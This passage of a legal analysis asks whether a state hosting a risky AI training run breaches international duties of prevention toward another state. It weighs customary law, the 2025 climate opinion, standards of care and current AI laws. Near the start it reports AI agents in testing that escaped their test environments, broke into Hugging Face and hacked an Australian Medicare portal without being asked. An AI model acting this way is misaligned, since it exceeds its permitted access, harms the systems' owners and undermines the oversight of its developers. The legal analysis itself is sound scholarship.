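A model that attacked foreign power stations or hospitals without instructions would be the closest match to the accidental explosion, because nobody would have chosen the harm. International law does not treat a model as a person, so B could hardly argue that the model's own decision broke the causal link between the training and the harm. A failed power station or a stopped ventilator would clearly be a physical consequence.

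This danger can arise before a model is released. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing what works, and they also test unfinished models on tasks. A model that has tools and a network connection during training or testing can affect the outside world.

That happened several times in 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents were in internal testing and included a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI found that they had used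 four accounts on four other services. Porcaro describes the stolen data, which consisted of answers to a test of hacking ability, as "fairly benign".

The Hugging Face breach proves little about cross-border harm, because OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the events in the United States. But the entry also reports that no agent left OpenAI's network. This helps A because it suggests that a model can do harm elsewhere without copying itself out of the developer's systems, where the host state has authority over it.

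A breach in Australia is better evidence, because it did cross a border. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September.

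Nobody had told the agent to break in. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a fence that the agent had climbed, and said, "It wasn't asked to" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). A German wiki site may have been another foreign victim. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked it earlier in the year.

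The harm in Australia was very small. The agent read parts of some program files and settings, listed other files and created one small test file on the server. It saw combined medical statistics but no patient's records, and the government has since published the information. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Significant harm has to be more than detectable, and Australia had not detected this breach until OpenAI reported it. The International Law Commission accepts that what counts as significant changes over time, so a government might later take a stricter view of such intrusions. For now, the Medicare breach would probably fail the third and fourth tests.

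A can still use it to show what an informed observer ought to expect. Before 2026, B might have said that a model breaking into foreign computers during development was a fantasy, but it can't say that now. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments.

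B would reply that an agent which reads health statistics is far less dangerous than one that kills 10 million people. Marles himself said the fence was not "particularly high". This is a fair objection. The incidents show that a model can act abroad without anyone intending it, but A needs other evidence that the company's model could kill on a large scale.

### A user who builds a weapon

Misuse fits the Articles less well. Suppose the company releases its model and a terrorist uses it to design a biological weapon. The weapon's effects would be physical, but a person would have decided to build and use it, much as a government decides to fire the weapons in its stockpile.

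A would naturally respond that misuse is foreseeable. Porcaro notes that in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to try to compromise American government systems. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that well-known ways of manipulating an AI system do not break the chain of causation, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might. He is writing about cyber systems that states themselves deploy, but the same reasoning applies to a company that knows how people trick its models.

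Foreseeability does not answer the stockpile example, because the International Law Commission left out the danger that a country may use its weapons in a war, even though anyone can foresee it. A would have to draw a distinction that is sensible but that the Commission did not make. A government controls its own stockpile and is responsible for its use under the law on force. A company that releases a model gives many strangers access to it, and the more users the model has, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it.

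A could instead rely on the Corfu Channel rule, under which Albania was responsible even though someone else had laid the mines. *Cyber due diligence in international law* distinguishes this rule from the no-harm principle. The rule covers acts by private people that are contrary to another state's rights, so it can apply even if the harm depends on a later human decision. But the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that, for cyber operations, the rule applied only to those already under way or imminent, and a weapon that an unknown user might design next year is neither. The Oxford report rejects that limit in favor of a test based on how much the state knows about the risk, however remote the harm may be.

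Even then, A would mostly be objecting to the model's release. Training gives the model its dangerous knowledge, but until release only the company's staff can misuse it. On this route, A would have better grounds for demanding tests and access controls before release than for demanding that B stop the training run.

### Theft of the model

The risk of theft ties the danger more closely to training, because a run that produces a capable model creates a file worth stealing, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Hugging Face breach is also relevant, because the intruder obtained credentials from a company whose business is storing other people's models.

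But thieves have to decide to steal the model and then decide to use it. If they use it as a weapon, B can cite the stockpile example again. A has a stronger argument if the thieves strip out the safeguards and then lose control of the model. Nobody would have chosen the catastrophe in that case, and A could describe the theft as a leak that B allowed through poor security, like a toxic chemical escaping from a badly guarded plant. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical can escape without being stolen.

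A's claim against B is harder to make if the thieves run their copy in State C, because the activity that does the damage then takes place in C, which has its own duty of prevention. B would still have to answer for the period when the file was on its territory. A should therefore direct this part of its claim at how the company stores and protects the model.

### Economic disruption

The last route is the weakest. Suppose that the model does nothing violent but puts half of A's workers out of a job. The International Law Commission excluded harm from state policies in "monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". A could point out that a private company's product is not a state policy, but the harm would still have to come from physical consequences, and unemployment does not. A long series of human choices, all made after the model's release, would also separate the training run from the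 lost jobs, as employers bought the model and customers preferred cheaper goods.

The law may be moving slightly toward recognizing economic harm. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, calls it an "emerging category" of significant cyber harm. To judge how serious such harm is, Kreuzer looks at violations of intellectual property rights and trade secrets, which are closer to theft than to competition from a better product. A would gain very little by adding lost jobs to its claim, and B could then dismiss the whole complaint as the protest of a country without a large AI laboratory.

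## Whether the duty to prevent harm binds states beyond environmental law

Even if a court agrees with State A that the training run is a hazardous activity under the 2001 Articles, State B can reply that the Articles are not a treaty, and that the customary duty of prevention, which does bind it, protects the environment and does not cover software. This is probably B's best reply, because most modern judgments on the duty concern pollution, rivers or the climate.

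A cannot prove a customary rule specific to AI training, because it would struggle to name a government that has stopped a training run because it believed it owed this to its neighbours. A therefore has to argue by deduction that a general rule already binds B and that AI training falls under it, so the dispute is about how general that rule is.

### Where the duty came from

The duty to take care is older than environmental law. In *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, Ridings (2025) traced it from disputes about neutrality, the treatment of foreigners and the protection of diplomats to the Trail Smelter case, which applied it to pollution. In these cases a state, or people under its jurisdiction, had harmed another state or its rights. *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), her proposal for the Commission's study, described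 the underlying idea as protecting the rights and interests of other states.

The Corfu Channel judgment is the most useful of these precedents for A. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the Court based Albania's duty on general principles, including "elementary considerations of humanity". That reasoning doesn't depend on the environment, and the judgment's date, 1949, doesn't prevent it from applying to AI. Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology, and that the Court has applied the ban on force to every kind of weapon.

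The 2001 Articles also define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. If an explosion at a chemical plant in B killed 1,000 people in A but did not damage the environment, few lawyers would deny that B had owed A a duty to take care beforehand. B would have to concede that the duty protects people directly. It could still argue that the duty covers only harm that travels through air, water or soil, but this is the argument about physical consequences again, which concerns how the harm reaches A rather than what the law protects.

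Separate rules on neutrality, embassies and the treatment of foreigners required states to take care, but this does not prove that a single rule requires it everywhere. Neil McDonald, a British international lawyer, argued in a 2019 article that no general principle of due diligence exists. In his view, due diligence is part of particular rules, so a lawyer must always start by identifying the particular rule that applies.

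A loses little by accepting this, because it already pleads due diligence only as the standard for the duty of prevention. But McDonald's argument makes A's case depend more on the no-harm principle. A has to show that this principle applies beyond pollution, because a general expectation in international law that governments be careful would not be enough for A to win.

The wording of the Corfu Channel judgment makes it harder to extend the duty beyond environmental law, because it refers to acts contrary to other states' "rights". Ridings asks which rights trigger the duty, but has no settled answer. A, the harmed state, would cite the inviolability of its territory, which Huber mentioned in the Palmas award. B, where the training took place, might reply that an accident is not an act contrary to anyone's rights. The Trail Smelter award helps A, since nobody at the smelter was trying to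 damage farms in Washington State.

### The climate opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice held unanimously, in an advisory opinion, that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the climate system, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, but this one is the most authoritative recent account of the duty of prevention.

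How the Court reached that conclusion matters to A as much as the conclusion. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, describes the reasoning as a deduction. The Court began with general obligations from its earlier cases, including the Corfu Channel rule and the 1996 statement that states must respect the environment beyond their borders. From these it derived a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. Because the climate system is part of the environment, the duty applied to the climate too.

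Markus Gehring observes in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court analysed only very briefly whether the rule exists and simply referred to its own case law. In many earlier rulings it had weighed state practice carefully. A can therefore argue that the lack of state practice on AI training does not defeat its claim, since the Court itself applies old rules to new dangers by deduction. A can add that the Court still treats a case about naval mines as a source of the duty.

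B would dispute the last step of any such deduction. The climate is part of the environment, but an AI model is not, so A would have to derive a new duty from the general rule, which the Court did not do. The Court's conclusion covers harm to "the climate system and other parts of the environment", and the duty to co-operate that it also recognised is for protecting the environment. The 1996 statement has the same limit, since the Court placed the obligation in "the corpus of international law relating to the environment".

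The opinion does not decide whether the duty to prevent harm applies outside environmental law. The General Assembly had asked about greenhouse gases, so the judges had no reason to decide what else the Corfu Channel rule might cover. In a Cambridge lecture, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) considered whether the Court had allowed for a general duty not to harm other states or had confined due diligence to a standard of conduct. If the Special Rapporteur treats the question as open, A should not tell a court that the opinion settled it.

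A could instead argue that the catastrophe would be environmental harm. In 1996 the Court described the environment as the living space, health and quality of life of people, including future generations. A catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy all of these. But if every threat to human health were environmental harm, a murder would count too, and a court would be unlikely to go that far. The argument is stronger for some ways the catastrophe could happen. For example, if the company's model could cause a meltdown at a nuclear power station, A could rely on the environmental rule as it stands.

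The opinion also helps A with an objection based on treaties. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The convention does not specifically address human extinction, so B might argue that states have now considered AI and chosen which dangers to regulate.

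Several participants in the climate case similarly argued that the climate treaties had displaced the general rules. The Court rejected this argument, as Mayer explains, because it found neither an actual inconsistency between the treaties and those rules nor a discernible intention to displace them. A treaty that does not mention extinction is hardly inconsistent with a duty to prevent it. So the Framework Convention should not stop A from relying on custom, although it does not help prove that the custom exists.

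### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues reach a binding duty by a different route, through the precautionary principle and human rights. The precautionary principle holds that when harm could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they generally agree that the risk is not zero.
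2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it has expanded to cover any existential risk to humanity.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them.
4. Read together with precaution, the right to life requires states to regulate AI now, before the danger is certain.

A "non-zero" risk is a very low threshold. Almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster, and a principle that applied to all of them would give governments no guidance. The article also cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is better evidence of danger, but it is old and concerns the whole field. A's case is stronger than the article's because A has a developer's own estimate for one particular run.

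The claim about precaution is the easiest to attack. General principles are a source of law separate from treaties and custom, so if precaution were a binding principle, A would not need to show state practice. But Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. The International Court of Justice gave it a smaller role in 2025. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court listed precautionary measures, "if necessary", among the things that due diligence may require. On that approach, precaution affects how a state performs an existing duty, and the duty itself needs another legal source.

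The principle also developed largely in environmental law, so A would have to show that it applies outside that field, which is the point in dispute. Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution was always meant to protect people. That may well be true, but a rule's purpose does not determine its scope. Governments can care about human health and still agree only to a rule about pollution.

The right to life is the strongest part of the argument, because it protects people whatever the cause of death. State A would not need to prove that computation is physical or that a model is like a smelter. If State B has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as most states have, the duty binds it by treaty.

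A faces a difficulty because its people live outside B, and states generally owe human-rights duties to people within their jurisdiction. The law has been moving in A's favour. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, notes that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, took this view of the right to life, saying that states should address corporate activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind states, and the United States has long resisted applying the Covenant beyond its own territory.

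In the invented case, A can avoid much of that dispute because the company's estimate concerns a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including everyone in B. B has a duty to protect its own population from foreseeable threats to life, and the same safeguards would protect A's 10 million people. If both states have joined the Covenant, A can argue that B owes performance of this duty to all the other parties, even when the victims are B's own citizens. This argument would not help A if the danger were a model that might disable A's power grid but leave B unharmed.

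Part of Druzin and colleagues' conclusion holds even if a court rejects their view of precaution. A state that knows of a credible threat to its population has to respond to it. But the right to life protects individuals and does not give a neighbouring government a role in managing the risk. State A could use the right to argue that State B must regulate the company, but it would be a poor basis for demanding that B notify or consult A.

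A growing number of lawyers want international law to do more about AI. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, by Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton, responded to technology leaders' warnings about AI by urging international legal efforts to regulate it. Such appeals don't show that existing rules are inadequate, though B may argue against A that nobody would want new rules if the old ones were enough. Governments negotiated three climate treaties, and the Court still held that customary law binds them as well.

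### The dispute over cyberspace

Cyberspace provides the most awkward evidence for the view that the duty to prevent harm binds states beyond environmental law, because governments have argued for years about whether such a duty exists there. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use information technology to commit wrongful acts from their territory. The experts' successors kept the norm in 2021 and, UNIDIR notes, did not ask states to monitor all activity on their territory. According to UNIDIR (2023), one of states' main disagreements is still whether the norm is only an expectation or also a legal obligation.

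In the national views of experts in the 2021 process, published by the United Nations, Britain reasoned that because states had called the norm non-binding, there was not yet enough practice to establish a customary rule of due diligence specific to cyberspace. The United States went further, saying it had not found the practice and legal acceptance needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation. Israel had expressed similar doubts the year before. EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* also describes differences between European and Chinese views.

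B would argue that governments still cannot agree that they must stop hostile hacking from their territory, despite decades of experience with it, so they can hardly have accepted a binding duty over AI training, which few of them have thought about.

But a voluntary norm can exist alongside a binding rule. Digital Watch's *First Report of the UN OEWG on Cybersecurity* summarises a later UN document in which states agreed that such norms do not replace or alter their obligations under international law. So a government that calls the norm voluntary has not necessarily denied that the Corfu Channel rule applies online.

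Other governments say openly that the rule applies. One national statement in the Cyber Policy Portal, an online database, quotes the Corfu Channel formula as a general obligation under customary law. In another, a government accepts that most thinking about due diligence comes from environmental law, but considers it clear that due diligence applies to cyber operations as a general principle. It says a state must take reasonable and feasible measures once it is aware of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to carry out potentially harmful cyber activities. If A sent B the company's document, B would know of a planned activity that the developer itself considers potentially catastrophic. It is less certain that a training run is a "cyber activity", since the drafters were probably thinking of hackers.

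The American position is also a bigger problem for A than the British one. Britain denied that a rule specific to cyberspace exists, which A can accept while still arguing that the older no-harm principle covers a danger of mass death. The United States denies a general obligation of due diligence, which is a direct obstacle to A's argument. But that denial is awkward for the United States, which won the Trail Smelter case, and it leaves room for specific duties to prevent particular kinds of harm.

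Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" character of this dispute, in which states either have accepted a special cyber rule or have no duty to take care online. They instead describe a patchwork of protective obligations. A could use that approach to plead the Corfu Channel rule, the no-harm principle and the right to life separately, so that losing on one would not defeat the others. A Just Security piece on AI agents says, more cautiously, that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow others to develop such agents on their territory.

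The cyber norm fits A's complaint poorly because it concerns wrongful acts, which in practice means hostile operations, whereas A mainly fears an accident in a lawful business. The norm is therefore of limited use to either side. A court would notice that some powerful governments resist binding duties of care outside the environment, but the dispute doesn't show that they think they may ignore a known risk of mass death abroad.

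### The unfinished treaty and the Commission's new study

B can also point out that the 2001 Articles have still not become a treaty after a quarter of a century, even though the Commission recommended that the General Assembly turn them into a convention. The Assembly did commend them to governments' attention in 2007. B would say that governments had a text ready that covered harm to people and property, and declined to be bound by it.

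The lack of a treaty is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Articles on State Responsibility have not become a treaty either, and courts apply them constantly. The International Court of Justice applied one of them in its climate opinion. Governments may leave a text alone because they fear that negotiation would weaken it, or because they have other priorities. Still, courts have confirmed many of the rules on responsibility as custom, one by one, across many fields, while they have confirmed the duty of prevention mostly in environmental cases. The lack of a treaty therefore does not prove B right, but A cannot rely on the Articles alone to show that the duty extends beyond environmental law.

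The International Law Commission could now address the gap in its study of due diligence. The General Assembly took note of the project in December 2025, according to the Commission's *Due diligence in international law*. Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, surveys the subject from the late nineteenth century onwards and sets out questions for later work. She proposes to look for elements of due diligence common to general international law and to special fields, potentially including cyberspace.

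The Commission debated the report from 30 June to 6 July 2026, and Ridings summed up the next day. According to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), the Commission adopted its chapter on the topic on 28 July. It had sent draft texts on piracy and non-binding agreements to its Drafting Committee that spring, but it sent none on this topic, so A can cite a study but no new rule.

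Mario Oyarzábal, an Argentine member of the Commission, addressed B's objection in his statement of 6 July. He warned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, since some of its elements may be too closely tied to that field. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had tried to study due diligence across fields but stopped because it lacked a workable method. He also accepted that the Commission might find no general rule.

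Oyarzábal suggested one way to untangle the terms:

- The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation.
- The prevention principle would develop that rule for environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of impact assessment.
- Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with the prevention principle.

The proposal gives A only part of what it wants. B could no longer say that it owes nothing outside environmental law, because the duty's foundation is general. But the more detailed duty, including the impact assessment that A most needs, would belong to environmental law, so A might end up with a rule that binds B but specifies very little about what B has to do.

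A could answer that a government must find out which activities are harmful before it can avoid allowing them. The no-harm rule itself would then require some kind of assessment, even without a formal requirement borrowed from environmental law. That reading is sensible, but Oyarzábal did not propose it, and his scheme is one member's suggestion, not the Commission's view.

According to his statement, several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and applies even below the usual threshold of significance. The Court did not adopt that position, but the states presented it as existing law. Such claims by governments are evidence of what states accept as legally required, and they are stronger evidence than the opinions of Commission members, who serve as individual experts.

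Governments had another opportunity to give their views when the General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, discussed the Commission's work. Its *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) lists meetings from 26 to 28 October. A's adviser should check what B has said there, in the climate proceedings and in UN talks on cyberspace. If B has already told other governments that the duty extends beyond the environment, it will struggle to deny this to A. B will certainly check A's own statements, so the adviser should review those too.

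## What the host state must do, and when it is in breach

Even if State A persuades a court that the duty of prevention covers the training run, it must still prove that State B broke that duty. The run alone does not prove this, because a careful government may allow a dangerous project. A has to identify what a careful government would have done and show that B did not do it. B will probably reply that nobody has suffered harm yet, so it cannot have broken a duty to prevent harm.

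### A standard of care that rises with the danger

Article 3 of the 2001 Articles requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The International Law Commission ranked these aims, so a state should first try to prevent the harm and, if it cannot fully do so, reduce the possibility of harm to the lowest point. B may be able to comply by imposing strong safeguards, because the Commission made the required care proportional to the risk and gave A no veto. Read literally, the Commission's ranking would go further and oblige B to cancel the run, since a run that never happens carries no risk.

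The Commission expected states to meet a much higher standard of care for ultra-hazardous activities, both in designing policies and in enforcing them. The idea goes back at least to the *Alabama* arbitration, in which the United States argued for diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The tribunal seems to have preferred this to Britain's narrower definition.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has developed the same idea in two advisory opinions. In 2011, its Seabed Disputes Chamber said that the due diligence required of states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies is stricter for riskier activities and can become stricter as knowledge improves. In 2024, the full Tribunal said that the standard for greenhouse gas emissions that pollute the oceans is stringent because the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, and that it could be even stricter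 for pollution that crosses borders.

The International Court of Justice drew on both opinions in 2025. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025), the more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do.

None of these bodies gave a formula, but a rough calculation shows what proportional care could mean. Suppose another month of testing would cost the company $50 million and halve the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Expected deaths in A would fall by 50,000, at a cost of $1,000 per death prevented. B could hardly call that month disproportionate. If the same month reduced the risk by only one in a billion, it would prevent 0.01 expected deaths in A, and B could reasonably refuse to require it.

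### What the host state should know

In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster identifies seven elements in the Court's account of due diligence: appropriate measures, scientific information, international standards, a state's capabilities, precaution, impact assessment, and notification and consultation.

A state's duty to seek scientific information weakens any claim that it did not know of a risk. The Court held that states must "actively pursue" the information they need to assess a risk. The International Law Commission likewise thought that a state has a continuing duty to find out which activities are hazardous. If B's officials could have obtained the company's document by asking, their failure to ask would count against B.

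The content of the science is a bigger problem for A. The Court made the standard more demanding where generally recognised evidence shows that significant harm is highly probable. For the climate, it could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The International AI Safety Report, first published in 2025 by a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent for AI, but it records deep disagreement about catastrophic risks. A 1% chance is also not "highly probable". So A cannot claim the strict climate standard on the same grounds.

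A should rely instead on a passage that the Court adopted from the 2011 seabed opinion, under which a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A developer's written estimate that its own project could kill everyone is surely such an indication, unless B can show that the estimate has no basis. The Court told states to apply the precautionary approach "where applicable", but denying that it applies to AI would be a weak excuse for B not to read the estimate.

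### States with few experts

B might also say that it has no officials who understand AI. The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it. The International Law Commission expected more from a state with a developed economy and effective institutions than from a poorer one, but it expected every government to monitor hazardous activities.

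The Commission's earlier debates show why poorer countries wanted this allowance. Pemmaraju recounts that they had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where a multinational company headquartered in the United States owned the chemical plant. The host government might not know of such a plant's dangers or be able to discover them. In 1989 the Special Rapporteur, Barboza, proposed that a state should owe duties only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later added a presumption that the state had this knowledge or the means of getting it, but that did not satisfy many developing countries.

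A poor country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could make the same argument. But if the law excused it completely, developers would have a reason to train their most dangerous models wherever supervision was weakest. The Seabed Disputes Chamber saw this danger in deep-sea mining and warned against sponsoring states of convenience. It held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same duties, though what the precautionary approach requires of them can vary with their capability. The argument would not help B much if B is wealthy, because it could hire experts, borrow them from another government or make the company pay for independent ones.

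### Private companies

Where a private company carries out the activity, the International Law Commission limited the government's duty to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it, so B does not have to run the data centre itself. The Court also required effective monitoring and enforcement, which means that passing a good law is not enough if B does not enforce it.

A 1986 accident gives A a useful precedent. That November, a fire at a warehouse near Basel belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz sent pesticides into the Rhine and downstream into Germany. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence because it had not regulated the industry adequately, though by then the pollution had already happened.

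### A checklist for dangerous training

Applied to AI, the 2001 Articles suggest that a host state should have:

- a law that covers training, and not only the sale or public release of a model
- a requirement that developers get permission before a dangerous run starts
- monitoring by officials who can check what the company tells them
- the power to stop a run, and the willingness to use it
- emergency plans and a way of warning other states immediately

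Under Article 6, a company needs B's permission for a hazardous activity, for a major change to one, or for a change that would make a harmless activity hazardous. For example, a company with approval to train a model on an isolated network would need new permission before giving it access to the internet. B may choose the form of permission, so a licence from a new agency and a decision by an existing ministry would both count. If the company broke the conditions of its permission, B would have to respond, if necessary by withdrawing it. The International Law Commission assumed that a state which refuses permission will also stop the activity.

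Article 16 requires B to prepare emergency plans, together with A where appropriate. The Commission's examples of safety measures include training workers, monitoring facilities and setting up early warning systems. A data centre's plan should cover who can cut the power and the network connection, and how investigators would look for copies of the model. A would need to know which of its own networks to disconnect, and officials on both sides would need to be reachable at night.

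In an emergency, Article 17 requires B to notify A without delay and by the fastest means available. This duty falls on B's government, so it works only if the company must first tell the government. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach to Australia. A delay that long could be disastrous if a model were copying itself to other computers.

B can still dispute whether each article is customary law. A should therefore present the checklist mainly as evidence of what due diligence means in practice. B may not be in breach for missing one item if it controls the danger in another way.

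### How current laws compare

At the end of 2026, none of the main host jurisdictions fully meets this standard. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, California's frontier AI law (SB 53), American federal law and China's rules on AI.

| Requirement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US federal law | Chinese rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A law that covers training | Partly | Yes, through disclosure duties | No | Only in part |
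| Permission before a run | No | No | No | No general licence, but ethics review for some research |
| Monitoring | Fairly strong | Mostly company reports | Mostly voluntary testing | Strong for public services |
| Power to stop a run | No express power | No | Only general emergency powers | Broad administrative powers |
| Emergency reports | To EU and national authorities | To state authorities | No general AI duty | To Chinese authorities |
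| Duty to warn foreign states | No general duty | No | No | No |

**The European Union** comes closest on monitoring. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach this threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties, including with large fines.

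But the Act mainly regulates products on the European market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far officials can intervene in a training run. They can restrict or recall a model, but the Act gives them no express power to stop a run. The Act also excludes models developed solely for military or national security purposes. A government that relied on the Act alone could show that it had taken some action, but would struggle to show that it had the power to stop the run.

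**California's** SB 53, in force since January 2026, rightly counts the risk from developing or storing a model as a catastrophic risk, as well as the risk from releasing it, but gives the government few powers over that risk. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

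Under SB 53, a developer could report a 1% risk of catastrophe and then start the training run, because the law does not require the state's approval. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a large run. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An intrusion like the Medicare breach probably would not qualify, because nobody was hurt.

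**American federal law** does worst. In 2023 President Biden used emergency production powers to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Federal experts test some models, mostly under voluntary agreements. The United States could not excuse itself by saying that California is responsible for regulating AI, because international law treats the conduct of regional governments as the conduct of the state. It could cite California's SB 53 as part of its effort, but it would struggle to explain why the federal government was trying to weaken such laws without replacing them.

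**China** has strong powers but uses them mainly for other purposes. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and registration for many services offered to the public, but they exempt research and development that has not led to a public service. Separate rules require an ethics review before certain kinds of research begin, including work on some highly autonomous systems. This is the closest any of the four comes to prior authorisation, but review by an ethics committee within a company or university is not a government decision. China would pass on its practical ability to stop a run but fail if it had not asked whether the run endangered other countries.

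B could use this comparison in its defence, arguing that if no major host state requires permission for training, a "good Government" does not need to either. The argument is serious because the Court counts current international standards among the elements of due diligence, and no accepted standard for AI includes a licence. A could answer with the *Alabama* award, in which the tribunal did not accept that ordinary domestic practice was enough. But Britain was defending its own practice in that case, whereas B can cite the practice of almost every state.

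State A should ask whether any official in State B examined this particular run, knowing of the 1% estimate, and decided that it could safely go ahead. That would be a wiser basis for A's claim than the lack of a licensing law. If no official made such a decision, B could hardly defend itself by saying that other governments are careless too. Basing the claim on the missing decision also leaves B free to use whatever powers it already has.

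### B's argument that nothing has happened yet

Even if B has done nothing, it can argue that it is not yet in breach. Under Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs.

The leading example is Bosnia's case against Serbia at the International Court of Justice, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. The Court held that Serbia, which had close political, military and financial links with those forces, had failed in its duty to prevent genocide. It also explained that a state breaches this duty only if genocide actually takes place, so Serbia would not have been responsible for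 failing to restrain the killers if they had changed their minds.

If the same rule applied to dangerous training, B could take no precautions and, on the company's figure, still escape responsibility 99 times out of 100.

### Why B can probably be in breach now

A can first point out that the judges expressly said they were not laying down a general rule for every treaty or other legal norm that requires states to prevent something. The Genocide Convention, which they were interpreting, requires states to prevent a crime, whereas Article 3 of the 2001 Articles also requires them to minimise a risk, which exists before anyone is hurt. Similarly, an owner who locks a building's fire exits breaks the safety rules before there is a fire.

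The 2025 climate opinion supports this reading. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), Jutta Brunnée, a law professor in Toronto, quotes the Court's statement that a state may be responsible for a wrongful act "whether that act causes harm or not". In her view, A would need to prove harm only if it wanted compensation. She adds that the duties to stop a breach and not to repeat it apply even without harm.

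Brunnée admits that the Court's earlier judgments seemed to support the opposite view. In 2015, it found that Costa Rica had wrongly failed to assess the effects of a road beside the San Juan River before building it. But it found no breach of the substantive duty to prevent harm, because Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. The climate opinion is later and unanimous, but it is only advisory, and climate change was already causing harm. The Court has not yet held a state responsible for breaching the substantive duty when the only complaint was a risk of harm.

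The 2011 seabed opinion also gives A some support. Under the treaty on deep-sea mining, a sponsoring state is liable only if its failure to carry out its responsibilities causes damage. The Seabed Disputes Chamber described this as an exception to customary law, under which a state can be liable even without material damage.

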